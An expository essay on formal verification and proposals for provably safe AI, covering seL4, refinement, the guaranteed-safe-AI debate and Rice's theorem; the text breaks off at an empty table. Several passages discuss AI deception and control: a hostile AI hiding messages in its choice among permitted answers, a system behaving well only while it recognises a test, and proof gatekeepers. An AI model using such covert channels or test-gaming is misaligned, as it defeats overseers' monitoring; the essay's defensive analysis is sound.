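# Formally verified software and control systems as places where AI safety can be proved today

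## What a formal proof about a system says

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking the proof, that a system meets a written specification in every case that a model of the system covers. Engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic libraries and the controllers of trains and aircraft. But it has remained a specialist pursuit because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, writing the proofs takes PhD-level training and a great deal of labour. Since 2025 AI systems have written such proofs, which has drawn the subject into the debate about AI safety. Some researchers regard verified software as the first working example of provably safe AI, while others regard it as a useful engineering tool with little bearing on whether an AI system will do what people intend. Judging between these views requires a fairly exact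 idea of what a formal proof establishes, and a six-line program can illustrate most of it.

### The maximum of a list

*AlphaVerus* (2024), a paper on generating verified code with AI, divides verified software into a specification, an implementation and a proof. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. The implementation is the code that runs, and the proof is the argument that the code meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof.

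Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list *a* of *n* whole numbers, a[0] to a[n−1]. The following program does it:

```
largest := a[0]
i := 0
while i < n:
    if a[i] > largest then largest := a[i]
    i := i + 1
return largest
```

The program takes the first element as its candidate, walks along the list, and replaces the candidate whenever a larger element turns up. Its specification has one precondition, which whoever calls the program must guarantee: the list is not empty. It also has two postconditions, which the program must guarantee in return. Writing *m* for the result:

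- the result is at least every element: a[i] ≤ m for every i from 0 to n−1;
- the result is an element: m = a[i] for some i from 0 to n−1.

Neither postcondition is enough alone. A program that returned the true maximum plus one would satisfy the requirement that the result be at least as large as every element, and a program that always returned a[0] would satisfy the requirement that the result be an element. Together they allow exactly one result. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, an example file packaged with the verification tool Dafny, states the same two conditions and includes a proof of this uniqueness. If m and m′ both satisfy the specification, then m ≤ m′ because m is an element, and m′ ≤ m because m′ is an element, so they are equal.

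The proof that the program meets this specification must cover lists of every length, even though the number of times the loop runs depends on the length. It can do this with a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that *largest* is an element of the list, *i* is at most *n*, and *largest* is at least as large as every element already visited, a[0] to a[i−1].

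At the start, i is 0 and the candidate is a[0]. The candidate is an element of the list and the program has visited nothing yet, so the invariant holds. Now suppose it holds at the top of some pass. If a[i] is larger than the candidate, a[i] becomes the new candidate. It is an element of the list, and it is larger than the old candidate and therefore larger than everything visited before it. If a[i] is not larger, the candidate stays and is already at least a[i]. Either way, the invariant still holds after i goes up by one. The loop stops only when i is no longer below n, and since i is at most n, it must then equal n. The program has then visited the whole list, so the invariant yields both postconditions. The loop does stop, because n − i falls by one on each pass.

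This argument covers every list because it doesn't depend on particular numbers or a particular length. A test covers only the list it is run on. There are 2³²⁰ lists of ten 32-bit numbers, roughly 10⁹⁶, so any test suite could cover only a tiny fraction even of those. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) observe in *Verified but Vacuous* that passing a test suite shows only that no tested input triggered a bug.

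A programmer might set the candidate to 0 at the start instead of a[0]. The program will then pass every test on a list that contains a positive number, but it will return 0 for the list −5, −2. Testing catches this only if someone tries a list of negative numbers. A proof attempt fails at its first step, because 0 need not be an element of the list. Freer and Subramanian (2026) write in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that a wrong assumption generally shows up as a step that nobody can prove. Their example from industry is Cedar, an authorization system at Amazon Web Services, where the formal model exposed four bugs that testing had missed.

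Even in this small example, the guarantee has limits. The proof establishes nothing about an empty list, which fails the precondition. It also shows only that the code meets the specification, not that the specification captures what was wanted. *claimcheck* (2026), a paper on whether specifications match requests, points out that the English request is never part of the verification.

### Proof assistants and automated verifiers

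There are two main ways of producing such a proof, and they divide the labour between human and machine differently.

An automated verifier, such as Dafny or Verus (a tool for the programming language Rust), works on code that the programmer has annotated with preconditions, postconditions and invariants. It turns the code and annotations into logical conditions, much like the steps of the argument above, and passes them to a solver, a program that tries to settle logical questions automatically. For the maximum program, the human writes the specification and the invariant, and the solver does the rest. Debian's file does not even include a proof that the answer is unique, because Dafny finds one by itself. If the programmer leaves out the invariant, verification fails although the program is correct. The course notes *Setup & Installation* explain that Dafny then lacks a statement of what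 the candidate variable stands for halfway through the loop. On harder programs the solver gets stuck more often, and the human has to supply intermediate lemmas. According to *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms, such programs typically also require "ghost" variables. These exist only for the proof, for instance to record which points of a network a search has already visited.

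In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), people write the proof itself. They state a theorem, then use commands called tactics to reduce each goal to simpler ones. Freer and Subramanian show this on a one-bit cipher, where the theorem is that encrypting a message twice with the same key gives the message back. One command splits the problem by the value of the message, another splits it by the value of the key, and the computer settles the four resulting cases by calculation. Most theorems about software take far more work, and the person writing the proof has to find inductions and lemmas that a solver might otherwise have found. But a proof assistant can express nearly any mathematics, and the result is a complete proof that a separate program can check. Proof assistants and solvers overlap. Lean, for example, aims to combine a small trusted checker with the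 convenience of solvers, according to its reference manual.

### The trusted base and refinement

The trusted base is everything unproved that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For the maximum program in Dafny, it includes the specification, Dafny's translation of the code into logical conditions, the solver, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, and the processor that executes them. An error in any of these could give a user a wrong answer even though the proof appears valid.

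Different tools have different trusted bases. Lean's excludes tactics, because every tactic has to produce a full proof for the checker, so a bug in a tactic cannot let a false theorem through. Freer and Subramanian put Lean's reference checker at about 8,000 lines of code. That is small for software but too long to rule out mistakes by reading it, so several people have written independent checkers. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes one written in Lean itself, which ran between 20 and 50 per cent slower than the original, and proves parts of the checking procedure correct. Anyone who runs the verified program must still trust the compiler, because the theorem concerns the program's mathematical meaning and the compiler has to preserve that meaning.

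Refinement, the usual way of shrinking this remainder, is a proof that a more abstract description allows every behaviour of a detailed system. Suppose the abstract description requires the position of a largest element, but any of them will do in a tie. For the list 3, 7, 7, counting from 0, it allows the answers 1 and 2. A loop that replaces its candidate only when it meets a strictly larger element always returns 1. The loop's behaviours are a subset of the allowed ones, so any property that holds for all allowed behaviours also holds for the loop.

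Refinement means that one set of behaviors is a subset of another, so refinement proofs can be chained, which makes the method practical. If the machine code refines the source program, and the source program refines the specification, then the machine code refines the specification, and one no longer has to trust the compiler that produced it. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 and the verified C compiler CompCert both rest on proofs of this kind. Refinement does not always preserve secrecy, however, so confidentiality needs a separate proof. For example, a program that may return either 1 or 2 could choose between them according to a bit of someone's password. Each answer is permissible, but the pattern of answers leaks the password.

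### Why the finder of a proof need not be trusted

The loop invariant took some insight to find, but checking it took three routine steps. Proofs are generally easier to check than to find, and much of the interest in AI-written proofs depends on this.

A formal proof is a sequence of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program can check the proof one step at a time, and the work grows roughly with the proof's length. Finding the proof requires choosing the right step at each point. If a proof has 50 steps, with ten plausible moves at each, a blind search faces 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, while the checker reads only 50 steps. Real searches do much better than blind ones, but stating a theorem in Lean doesn't guarantee that any automated search will find its proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, compare a proof to a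 needle in a haystack, which is hard to find and easy to recognise. They add that a checker can be written by humans in a few hundred lines of code.

An accepted proof therefore gives the same assurance whether a person, a solver or a language model produced it, even if the method is one that nobody understands or that fails nine times in ten. Kleppmann notes that if a language model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

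A result from pure mathematics gives an idea of how far formal proof can go. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's AI model Claude, in about six weeks according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any human to check, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported. The Lean community certified it the next day. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a reposted news item whose figures deserve some caution, says one independent checker accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in a little over three. Two of the checkers have themselves been formally proved unable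 to accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound, according to the community's statement in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by ENTER.CO, considered the proof extremely likely to be correct and said that no human understood it yet.

Proofs from untrusted authors require some precautions, because the author could prove a different theorem from the one requested or add the conclusion as an extra assumption. Lean's manual, which mentions "unaligned AI" as one such case, therefore advises users to write the statement themselves in a trusted environment and use a separate tool to compare it with what the submitted proof establishes. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two independent tools made this comparison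 in the Riemann case, using the statement in Mathlib, the community's shared library of mathematics. People can then read the statement instead of the proof, which is usually much longer.

### From a program to a world: guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems. The proposals share three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of the system's environment that can be used to work out the effects of a given output. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* provides a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. This guarantee may be a proof that failure is impossible, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes exact as computing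 time increases.

A world model is needed because people usually care about outcomes rather than outputs. A self-driving car outputs commands to the steering and brakes, but one cannot tell from these commands alone whether the car will hit a pedestrian. One also needs a description of the car, the road and the pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs.

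The maximum program's specification consists of its two postconditions, and its verifier is Dafny with the solver. Its world model, loosely speaking, describes how a machine carries out assignments, comparisons and loops, and assumes that the list is not empty. An ordinary verified program is then a case of guaranteed safe AI whose world model covers nothing outside the computer. One of the paper's examples comes close to this. It is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust, and its world model contains only constraints on the programs' inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do. For a self-driving car, the world model has to contain other road users, the weather, the street layout and the preferences of the people involved, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect that engineers would have to learn some of this from data.

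Any error in the world model weakens the guarantee, even if the proof is flawless. Suppose a proof shows that a system stays safe for *n* steps relative to a world model, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, one should then believe that the system will stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent.

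Three further terms recur in the dispute over what verified software shows. *Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. It can fail because the written goal differs from the intended one or, as Dalrymple and colleagues stress, because a system trained on a correctly written goal ends up pursuing something else. *Alignment difficulty* is how much effort and new science it would take to align very capable AI systems, and researchers disagree widely about it. An *open-world guarantee* covers a system whose environment, including people and adversaries, nobody has fully described in advance. The maximum program doesn't need one, because a single precondition describes everything it can encounter.

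## Three views of what verified software shows about AI safety

Everyone in this debate agrees that a proof about the maximum program is worth having. They disagree about how far the method can be extended to chips, laboratory machines and AI models, and about whether extending it would solve the problems that worry alignment researchers. Some see verified software as a first step toward provably safe AI. Others think it is useful but can't replace alignment work. A third group holds that the method works only where there are complete symbolic rules, and that such rules cover very little of the physical world.

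### Verified software as the start of a path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people in every area, to hack computers as well as the best human hackers. They also expect some of it to be hostile or in hostile hands. They consider tuning a model towards human preferences valuable but inadequate, partly because it does nothing about open models that someone else has put to harmful use. They argue that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so protection can be built into the computers and machines through which an AI would have to act.

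Tegmark and Omohundro argue that such a barrier would hold even against an AI cleverer than its builders, because no intelligence can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. People could require an AI to submit each proposed action with a proof that it obeys a written safety rule, and a simple checker would allow only the actions whose proofs pass. The check doesn't depend on whether the AI is aligned, just as mathematicians can accept a proof without trusting its author.

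They propose three steps. First, AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge. Second, AI rewrites these as *proof-carrying code*, George Necula's 1990s idea of software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Third, a worldwide standard requires powerful hardware and operating systems to run only code with an acceptable proof. Neural networks would help find the algorithms and proofs, but the deployed systems would generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify.

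Software comes first because the method already works there. Tegmark and Omohundro cite the seL4 kernel, which took people a "gargantuan effort" to verify, and count on AI to make such work fast and cheap. Some valuable specifications are also short. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025) presents the current form of the idea, in which people use a powerful neural network to write verified code and then deploy the code instead of the network. His group was applying this to the messaging app Signal. He also conjectures that people can extract a larger share of a network's knowledge as the network becomes more intelligent, which might make superintelligent AI more controllable. If he is wrong, the abilities of the most capable networks will be the hardest to move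 into verified code.

A proof about a program assumes that the processor works correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Following Tegmark and Omohundro, they propose starting with simple components such as sensors, memory devices and microprocessors. Each would have a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification, and a protocol that reveals failure or tampering. One example is a sensor that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. Engineers would then combine such components into larger systems and use the components' proofs to build proofs about those systems.

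The path then extends to machines that act on the world. Tegmark and Omohundro's main device is the "provable contract", secure hardware that checks a formal rule before it allows a physical action. They give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and spreads the virus by drone. With provable contracts, the design software would not produce a design without a proof that it was safe for humans, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would run without a proof of safety. In an earlier talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explains that "provable" here means that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, not that a judge would be persuaded.

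In their 2024 essay *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro extend the path to money, voting and contracts, and give it a timetable. They reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at a human PhD level within about two years. They therefore advised people to prepare specifications and plans rather than build much with the tools then available, since a verified controller that took a team a year to build in 2024 might take an afternoon in 2026. The forecast about theorem proving has held up well, but their hopeful scenario, in which a model fine-tuned in 2025 rewrites the world's software and security holes rapidly disappear, has not happened.

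Dalrymple and colleagues argue more cautiously for the same direction, starting with the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. Testers can always miss a failure that an adversary will find, and a system that recognises a test can behave well only while the test lasts. They argue that other kinds of engineering became safe through theory. About a quarter of the bridges that Americans and others built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of structures has since brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

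They also treat assurance as a matter of degree. They rank world models from Level 0, where there is no explicit model, to Level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. A black-box simulator trained on data is at Level 1, a causal model fully audited by human experts is at Level 3, and a model proved to be a faithful abstraction of physical law is at Level 4. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with standardised tests at Level 2 and strong guarantees beginning at Level 8, where the verifier can quantify what it has not yet covered. Engineers can mix levels within one system, for example by using a rigorous model of the sensors and a weaker one of the people nearby. But a claim that depends on how those people behave can be no more reliable than the weaker model.

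Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model yields a weaker guarantee rather than a false one. They add that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Both points seem right, but neither shows that the guarantee would be strong enough to rely on. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is less convincing, because a safety proof must cover every plan an attacker might try, while the attacker only needs to predict how one working plan will unfold. Also, even if an AI can predict something, people may not be able to write the prediction down in a form they can audit.

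Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio of approaches that includes continued testing. They expect partial successes, such as remote kill switches and AI hardware that provably works only in certain places, to be useful even if the ambitious versions of their approach fail.

### Useful, but no substitute for alignment work

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that he quite likes formal verification but objects to overclaiming. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to check whether software has a stated property by trying it on randomly generated inputs. In a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay, he says that he declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, although he supports the research as part of a diverse portfolio.

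His first argument is that even a small language model contains a few billion numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Verifiers can simplify the task by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers, but then the conclusion may be irrelevant, because rounding errors cause faults in practice. Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, largely agrees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She replies that the approach was never meant to prove things about the inside of a large model. The proof concerns what the model's output would do according to the world model. Omohundro makes the same reply in a comment on her essay. He calls the checker between the AI and the world a "gatekeeper", and it can work without any understanding of the AI.

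Hatfield-Dodds thinks this arrangement just moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. His example is the DNA synthesiser. Biologists do not know what much of human genetic material does, so proving that a new sequence is safe for humans would, he says, take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

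Omohundro answers that he and Tegmark never proposed to determine automatically which sequences are safe. He says a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. This is far more feasible, since comparing a sequence with a list requires no biology, although the board would still have to consider whether someone could join permitted fragments into a dangerous whole. But it is narrower than what the two papers describe. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of design software that produces nothing unless it is provably safe for humans, and Dalrymple and colleagues wrote of an AI that checks the risk of a given sequence against a conservative limit. Hatfield-Dodds's criticism is fair when applied to those passages, but it doesn't apply to the list proposal.

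In his remaining argument, he accepts that AI can write verified software. He broadly favours such software but denies that it could replace generally capable AI. He thinks explicit software will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning is best at. Developers who used only verified tools would therefore be uncompetitive, and somebody would have to deal with the risks of the machine-learning systems that remained in use. Tegmark and Omohundro partly agree, noting that learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code by hand, but they hope to extract the learned algorithms and rewrite them as verified code. However, Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, which suggests that in many fields the skill itself will be hard to write out.

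Omohundro replies that a powerful AI that accepts only formal problem statements, and returns solutions with proofs, could solve any problem that humans want solved. That may be true of designing a circuit, but it is hard to see how it could be true of translating a poem or comforting a patient, because nobody has a formal statement of success for either. Ammann herself excludes chatbots from the approach because she considers natural language too open a domain for anyone to specify safety in it. One reader of her essay asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be left if people used powerful AI only where they could verify its answers. Much of the argument about competitiveness depends on that fraction, and nobody in the exchange estimated it.

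Hatfield-Dodds also considers tools unstable, because a short loop can turn a powerful tool into an agent. Someone can ask the tool which action a robot should take next, send the answer to the robot and repeat. Omohundro accepts this danger and says it is why the infrastructure needs protection. He adds that governments could restrict powerful AI fairly easily if it needed trillion-dollar data centres, but that recent results with small models suggest it may not.

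A hostile AI could also hide a message in a correct answer. If a specification permits many answers, the AI's choice among them can carry information, just as a verified program can leak a password through its choice between two permitted results. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique, as it is for the maximum program. An AI that must give the unique answer or decline has two options, so it can pass on at most one bit. With 1,023 permissible answers and the option of declining, it could pass on ten bits. These figures exclude other channels, such as how long the AI takes to reply.

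In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but rigorous guarantees for advanced AI when they discuss importance. He calls the agenda "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair to a proposal less than a year old, with several projects under way and funding from ARIA, a British research agency. The complaint about scope is the strongest part of his case. Ammann describes the target as a secure container for AI that is too dangerous to deal with directly but not capable enough to discover new physics by computation alone, and she says the approach does not try to align the AI's goals. Given that description, she and Hatfield-Dodds disagree about how capable an AI the container could hold, but largely agree that alignment work is still necessary.

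Goldhaber and Omohundro propose several projects, including a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick. In a comment on their essay, Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would try to build the lock by the end of 2026 or that the attempt would fail in design, manufacture or use. The lock is a good test of their disagreement because it is a small physical object that people would try to defeat. Picking it requires no knowledge of human values, so failure would point to a difficulty with proving things about physical objects.

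### Where complete rules run out

Andrew Dickson goes further in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that formal verification derives guarantees from fully specified rules, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which anyone could derive the behaviour of real machines and people. The essay lists five limitations. Omohundro replied under it that he agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions, and Ammann later answered the points in detail.

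Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs in its onboard software would not make it fail. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or that its computer would not fail because of a short circuit or a defective transistor. By one estimate that Dickson cites, even perfect software would remove only about 20 per cent of the risk to Mars missions. He concludes that people will at best obtain guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's physical behaviour, over short periods.

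*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument, although the book expresses far more alarm about AI. The page argues that an AI may not behave as it was proved to, because people may be wrong about how the world works.

Omohundro replied that physicists have a complete theory of ordinary matter at everyday energies, and that engineers have tested models based on it. Others in the discussion pointed out that nobody can calculate most everyday events from that theory, and engineers use different approximations for different jobs, often taken from experiment. This is a good objection, because a complete set of fundamental laws gives limited help to a verifier if the step from those laws to a lock or a drone depends on measurements and judgement about what to leave out.

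Ammann argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact, so her answer doesn't depend on complete physics. A model may specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, a proof that relies on it is sound even though nobody knows the actual temperature. Verification researchers call such a model a *sound overapproximation*, which allows everything the real system can do and usually much more. Refinement involves the same relation, but here the detailed system is part of the world. No proof checker can confirm that the model allows everything the world can do, so that claim must rest on science and measurement.

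Some of Dickson's criticism assumes that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. In a comment on the essay, Martinez Suñe objected that guaranteed safe AI does not rely on a zero failure rate, since the specification may set a permitted probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues do allow for such probabilities. But Tegmark and Omohundro write of AI that cannot do what is "provably impossible", which Dickson could reasonably take as a promise of certainty.

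The restriction to short periods may matter less than it seems. Ammann describes a system with two controllers, one advanced and unpredictable, the other simple and conservative. The proof only has to show that for the next couple of steps the system will stay in a state from which the simple controller can recover, not that the advanced controller is always safe. When the verifier can no longer prove this, the simple controller takes over. The guarantee depends on a world model, so it makes sense to monitor for signs that the model is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds commented that monitoring of this kind would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee, but that is a stronger objection to the word "guaranteed" than to the monitoring.

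Dickson's next limitation is complexity. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm a person would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann replies that this confuses precision with safety. Predicting how often a patient will cough might require such a simulation, but ruling out infection would not. She proposes modeling each pair of a viral protein and a protein on the surface of human cells to see whether it would let the virus in. If no pair would, the virus cannot infect anyone. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, because an overapproximation usually rules out some acceptable cases along with the dangerous ones.

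This reduction is clever, but Ammann admits that it is beyond current capabilities, and it covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions that someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into a human cell, which a proof about surface proteins would not address. He also asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot's answer will never contribute to misinformation, since the answer might end up in any speech or message. Ammann does not dispute this. She thinks the approach is best suited to well-understood fields that are not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and badly suited to problems that depend on what individual people do.

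Dickson's third limitation is that a model also needs data about the starting state of the system. Researchers at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and it took years of work and 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann again replies that exact data matter for exact predictions but not always for bounds.

Omohundro illustrated this with a mass on a spring in the discussion of Dickson's essay. A mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, at distance *x* from its resting point, obeys the equation m·x″ = −k·x. Its energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx², where *v* is its velocity. The energy changes at the rate v(m·x″ + k·x), and the equation of motion makes the term in brackets zero, so the energy stays constant. Since ½kx² cannot exceed E, the mass never moves further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. If the stiffness is 200 newtons per metre and the starting energy is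 at most 1 joule, we can prove that the mass always stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point without simulating the motion or knowing where the mass started.

The example also shows how such a proof can fail. If friction slows the mass, the energy falls and the limit still holds. If someone pushes the mass in time with its swing, the equation no longer describes the system and the mass can go past 10 centimetres. An adversary would look for such a push. Another participant doubted that such neat shortcuts exist for large neural networks. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems would be hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still constrain them and prove that they stay within the constraints.

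Fourth, Dickson expects help from AI to arrive too late. He grants that AI will get better at proving theorems, but he thinks modelling the world and writing specifications are harder. Experts have already spent millions of hours on that work, and he suspects that only a superintelligence could do much better, by which time the danger would have arrived too. Ammann expects narrower systems to help much sooner, by drafting parts of a model and producing counterexamples that expose gaps, while people audit the result. AI has since become much better at proof. Tegmark reports that success rates in automatic verification rose from 68 to 96 per cent in one year. This does little to settle the argument, because both sides predicted such progress. Evidence that AI can help people build trustworthy models of the physical world would count against Dickson's view.

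His last limitation is that a proof may not describe the particular machine it comes with. Suppose a DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it cannot make a dangerous sequence. The buyer can check the proof, but she also needs to know that it describes the machine on her bench, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need intensive and continuous physical inspection. Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a specific system, though she acknowledges that one must then trust the hardware. Her proposal would reduce inspection, perhaps greatly, but somebody would still have to establish that the machine contains the chip described in the proof.

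### What undecidability rules out

A different objection is that mathematics rules out provably safe AI. It relies on Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns properties of what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. According to the objection, if safety is such a property, nobody can ever decide whether an AI is safe.

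The theorem follows from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a perfect decider existed for the safety property "never returns 0". Given any program *p*, one could write a new program that runs *p*, ignores its result, and then returns 0. The new program returns 0 if *p* stops and never returns if *p* runs forever, so it is safe exactly when *p* never stops. One could therefore use the decider to determine whether any program stops, which contradicts Turing's result, so the decider cannot exist.

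Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it still allows a proof about one program. The maximum program has a property of the kind the theorem covers, and a few lines of argument proved it for lists of every length. Omohundro gives this answer in his reply to Dickson, where he discusses the closely related problem of whether programs stop. Engineers can design a system so that its safety has a proof, so they don't need to be able to verify any software they are given.

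A gatekeeper that requires proofs avoids Rice's theorem in the same way. It only has to check whether the proof attached to a program is valid. If the rules of proof are sound, no unsafe program can pass. But the gatekeeper will reject some safe programs, including some whose safety can't be proved in the system it uses. If every safe program had a proof, one could build the decider that the theorem rules out by searching for a proof of safety while running the program to see whether it returns 0, since one of the two would always succeed. Rejecting these programs is tolerable if people can find a provable program for each job that matters, which is an engineering question that the theorem doesn't settle.

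The main obstacle to verifying a trained neural network is the number of possible inputs, rather than undecidability. A typical network performs a fixed number of operations on an input of limited size, so in principle one could check every input, but there are far too many, which is Hatfield-Dodds's point about size. Undecidability becomes a problem again when an AI agent writes and runs its own programs, and a gatekeeper could then demand a proof for each one.

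### Where the views part

With the undecidability objection out of the way, the dispute comes down to these questions:

- Have verified operating-system kernels and compilers stayed free of the faults their proofs exclude, once users and attackers got hold of them?
- How much of a physical machine, such as a train or an aircraft, can a proof about its control software cover?
- Can AI write verified code and its proofs for real systems, at the scale that Tegmark and Omohundro's path requires?
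- Can anyone make sure that a specification captures what people wanted, and can anyone specify safety at all?
- Can proofs cover systems with learned components, or must they always work from outside?
- How far is it from closed systems, where engineers can list everything that may happen, to an open world with people and adversaries in it?
- If verification succeeds on all these counts, how much easier does it make the task of aligning very capable AI?

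## Have verified kernels and compilers held up in use?

The longest record belongs to seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers at NICTA and the University of New South Wales in Sydney finished verifying in July 2009. They have kept it verified through years of changes. A kernel runs with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do arbitrary damage. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved out whatever could run as an ordinary program, such as device drivers. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in their paper *seL4* that 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code remained.

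### From the specification of seL4 to its machine code

The functional correctness proof shows that the C code handles every request from every program as specified. It uses refinement to link an abstract specification of what the kernel does, an executable specification of how the kernel does it, and the C code that the compiler receives.

The scheduler decides which thread (a strand of a program's execution) runs next. The abstract specification allows it to pick any ready thread or leave the processor idle. The executable specification has it search queues from the highest priority to the lowest and stop at the first ready thread. The C code implements this search with pointers and arrays.

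Klein and colleagues treat each description as a machine that moves from state to state. To prove refinement, they define a relation R between the states of the detailed machine and those of the abstract one. It might, for example, match a linked list in memory with the set of threads that the list represents. They then prove the following for every possible step:

- if R(s, σ) holds and the detailed machine can move from s to s′, then the abstract machine can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

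If the two machines start in matching states, every run of the C code, however long, has a matching run of the specification. The reasoning is the same as for a loop invariant.

In this model, an ordinary program may change any memory it can reach, in any way, so the theorem also covers hostile programs. If the assumptions hold, no program can crash seL4 by passing it malformed arguments, no buffer inside the kernel can overflow, and every call to the kernel returns.

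The maximum program needed one invariant, while seL4 needed about 80, one of which is that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. Every kernel operation has to preserve all of them, and proving this took 80 per cent of the effort on the refinement between the abstract and executable specifications.

The 2009 proof stopped at the C code and assumed that the compiler would translate it correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team later removed this assumption without verifying the compiler itself. An automatic tool uses solvers to prove that the machine code the compiler produced for this kernel refines the C code. The team found no genuine compiler errors. Because the solvers are outside the proof assistant Isabelle, this step has a larger trusted base than the rest of the proof.

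### Keeping programs apart

The abstract specification is about 4,900 lines of Isabelle, and it is hard to tell from reading it whether a malicious program can tamper with another program. The team therefore proved two more properties of the specification. The first was integrity, which means that a program can change only what a written access policy allows. The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months, and the team could work with the specification alone because the refinement proof extends the result to the C code.

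Confidentiality was harder to prove because one can't tell from a single run what a program has learned. Suppose a policy forbids program A from learning anything about program B. Two states of the computer might look the same to A, though B's memory holds a 0 in one and a 1 in the other. If the computer takes one step from each state and the results still look the same to A, then A has learned nothing about B in that step. The proof has to establish this for all such pairs of states.

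Refinement doesn't automatically preserve secrecy, so the team first had to remove from the specification every open choice whose outcome a program could see. They also had to change the kernel's scheduler. Its decision about which group of programs to run next could depend on what another group was doing, which would have leaked information. The new scheduler moves between groups in a fixed rotation. All this took about 41 person-months.

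### What the proofs cost

Klein and colleagues kept unusually good accounts of the work up to 2013:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
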